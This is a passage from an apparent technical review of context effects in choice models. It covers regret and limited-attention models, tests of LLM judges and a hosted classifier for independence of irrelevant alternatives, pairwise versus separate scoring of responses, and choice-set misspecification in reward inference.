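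This model can reproduce any pattern of choices, so a good fit explains little by itself. When there are ten options, each has 512 terms. Zhang and colleagues use a neural network that calculates the terms from the options' attributes and lets the analyst limit how many options can interact.

Other models derive context effects from a specific cause. In the random regret model, people choose the option that they expect to regret least. The regret for option i is

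Rᵢ = Σⱼ Σₘ log[1 + exp(wₘ(φⱼₘ − φᵢₘ))]

where j runs over the other options and m over the attributes. The probability of choosing i is proportional to exp(−Rᵢ). Falling behind on an attribute adds more regret than an equal lead removes, so an option that is far behind on anything does badly. With a weight of 0.5 on both attributes in the table above, A's share is 50 per cent against B alone, 55 per cent when the decoy C joins them and 62 per cent when D does. The model thus produces both effects with no more weights than an ordinary logit.

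With only two options, the difference in regret is exactly w·(φ_A − φ_B), and the random regret model becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Pairwise data therefore can't show whether annotators maximise utility or minimise regret, although the two models make different predictions when there are three or more options.

Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, compare two models in which people pay limited attention to each attribute. In the first model, an option gets credit only for ranking first on an attribute, so the decoy C, which never ranks first, can't help A. In the second model, an option gets credit for its exact rank on each attribute. When C joins A and B, B drops from second to third on accuracy while A keeps its places, so A moves ahead. The decoy works like the second description of food in the Paris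 example, with attributes in place of annotators. But the second model can't produce the compromise effect, because with D present, A is second on both attributes and B is first on one and third on the other, so they still tie.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, explain context effects by the difficulty of making trade-offs. In their model, a person has a noisy impression of which of two options is better. The impression is clearer when the options are similar and clearest when one is better on every attribute. If a person can't decide between A and B, and is also shown an option C that is worse than A on every attribute but hard to compare with B, the comparisons with C give better evidence for A than for B.

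In choices between two options, the model predicts noise but no bias towards either. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer to a repeated question when the trade-offs were hardest than when they were easiest. Annotators may likewise be more consistent when comparing two drafts that differ by one factual error than when comparing two different essays, even if the gap in quality is the same. The scale μ would then vary from pair to pair, which would distort the weights as described in the previous section.

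### Tests on AI judges

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a third response affects how an LLM judge ranks two others. Each prompt had four responses. Llama 3 models ranked the first three, then ranked the first two with the fourth in place of the third. The table shows how often this swap reversed the order of the first two.

| Judge | Third response listed last | Third response listed first |
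|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The larger judge was more stable, but both judges reversed their rankings more often when the changing response came first. These rates don't show which kind of context effect occurred, because the researchers did not choose the third response to resemble either of the others or to be worse than one of them. In some of the reversals, the judge may also have rated the two responses so closely that any small change to the prompt would have switched their order.

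Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran a pre-registered test with more control over the added option. They studied Jev, a commercial model that receives a text, a question and a list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer. In most tests, Jev had to identify what a customer's message was asking for. They measured the log-odds between the right answer and the strongest wrong one, added a third answer, and measured the log-odds again. To separate the effect from random variation, they repeated the calls and varied the order of the answers, making almost 300,000 calls.

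Every kind of added answer changed the odds. In the two main datasets, the typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 from random variation alone. Even an answer on an unrelated topic, which received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability, shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23. A shift of 0.3 changes a probability of 70 per cent to roughly 63 or 76 per cent. Adding one answer (other than a paraphrase) changed the top answer in only 5 to 6 per cent of the banking questions, so these shifts matter less to a user who only wants the top answer than to a developer who uses the probabilities themselves, for example as training labels.

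The direction of the shifts fits the near-duplicate explanation. Adding an answer similar to the wrong one took probability from the wrong answer and moved the log-odds towards the right answer by 0.10, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 0.12. An attraction effect would have moved the log-odds towards the wrong answer.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer, as in the "feline" example, lowered the right answer's probability only from 65.6 to 64.0 per cent, whereas the logit predicts a fall to about 49 per cent. The paraphrase received about a third of the two wrong wordings' combined probability rather than half, so Jev did not treat them as fully equivalent. A nested logit with a λ of about 0.17 would reproduce these averages.

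The shifts grew with the length of the list, from 0.26 with four answers to 1.02 with 255 when the extra answers were unrelated to the question. Rajput and colleagues also tested a small model that scores each answer separately. Adding other answers hardly affected its odds, but a paraphrase of the wrong answer took a large share from the right one, as the logit predicts. A standard reward model also scores each response separately, so it satisfies IIA by design. Its scores will therefore give misleading choice probabilities when a list contains near-duplicates.

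The rejection of attraction applies only to the decoys that Rajput and colleagues used. These were similar to an existing answer but, unlike C in the table above, were not worse on every attribute. The questions also had right answers, so Jev did not have to weigh accuracy against brevity. Rajput and colleagues leave testing dominated decoys and comparing the results with people's choices to future work.

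A developer could run such a test by splitting annotators into three groups. The first would choose between A and B. The second would choose between A, B and a copy of A with an added factual error and some padding, and the third between A, B and a paraphrase of A. Suppose A gets 50 per cent of the choices in the first group. If it gets 58 per cent in the second, the flawed copy has acted as a decoy. If A and its paraphrase together get 50 per cent in the third, annotators treat them as one option. The same design would work for LLM judges.

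### Comparing two responses or scoring one

Showing annotators only two responses removes any effect of a third, but each response can still affect how the other looks. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the log-odds that A beats B are

(v_A − v_B) + (v_AB − v_BA)

where v_AB is what the presence of B adds to A. A single pair reveals only the total. If the developer has data on three pairs, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A should add up to zero when context has no effect and everyone has the same reward. In a related check, Tripathi and colleagues looked for cases where a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. They found them in 10.8 per cent of samples for the smaller Llama 3 judge and 7.6 per cent for the larger one. Random errors can also cause such cases.

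This check can also miss a context effect. Suppose a judge ignores a confident tone in a single response but notices it when the other response is less confident. The judge will favour the more confident response in every pair, and the reward model will fit these choices perfectly with a positive weight on confidence. To detect the effect, the developer has to compare the pairwise choices with scores the judge gives each response on its own.

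Tripathi and colleagues made this comparison using four judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded which of two responses the judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its facts. For a second test, they used pairs in which both responses followed all the formatting instructions, and told the judge to consider only those instructions.

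| Result | Judge compares the pair | Judge scores each response from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| New style reverses the preference | about 35% | about 9% |
| Judge rates two equally good responses as equal | 2–7% | 85–93% |

Separate scores were thus much less sensitive to style, and another test by Tripathi and colleagues suggests this isn't just because a seven-point scale misses small differences of every kind. They gave the judges one response that followed all three instructions and an assertive one that broke some of them. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply when the assertive response broke only one or two instructions, while the separate scores remained about as accurate. They recommend separate scores for tasks such as following instructions, where a response is right or wrong regardless of the other response.

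Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each answer, so adding other answers no longer affected the results. But picking the answer with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. With 128 answers, the gap was almost 16 points. Seeing the alternatives evidently helped Jev distinguish between similar answers, and it may help people too. Having people score answers separately also brings back the problem that some raters are more generous than others.

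Whether it is better to show annotators one response or two therefore depends on the attribute. An annotator can check the formatting or facts of a single response, but may need a second response to judge whether an explanation is as clear as it could be. If a developer uses pairs, matching each response with several randomly chosen others would average out some of the influence of any one of them, but always pairing a new model's responses with those of the same older model would not.

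### Options that the person never considered

An annotator's options are shown on the screen, but a robot that learns from someone's behaviour has to guess what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied the effects of guessing wrong. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices. But the shopper considered only one packet, so the choice contains no information about the weights they give to these attributes.

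Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrates the best available route across a grid with patches of lava. The robot inferred the weights using the logit formula, but with the wrong set of routes in the denominator. The researchers measured how much less reward it earned than a robot that knew the right set. The median loss was zero for every type of error they tested, because the robot usually chose an equally good route.

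The average loss depended on how the person's set of routes differed from the robot's. When one set contained the other and the best route was in both, the errors were neutral on average, with a loss of 0.04 in one direction and a gain of 0.04 in the other. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the person's routes plus a better one, and 2.06 when the best route was missing from the person's set and each set contained routes that the other lacked. In that last case, the person's choice could be the worst route in the robot's set, and the robot would then learn the opposite of what the person wanted.

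Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options when in doubt, because this makes the worst errors less likely. But this is not always safe. In the peanut example, the robot erred by including a packet that the shopper had not noticed.

The same difficulty arises when developers learn from ordinary use instead of paid comparisons. Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest several replies to a customer-service worker, who picks one or writes a new one. If the worker reads only the first suggestion and accepts it, a logit over all the suggestions will count the others as rejected. If the worker writes a new reply, the options included one that was not on the screen. Recording which suggestions the worker opened would make the assumed set of options more accurate, though a worker can open a suggestion without reading it.
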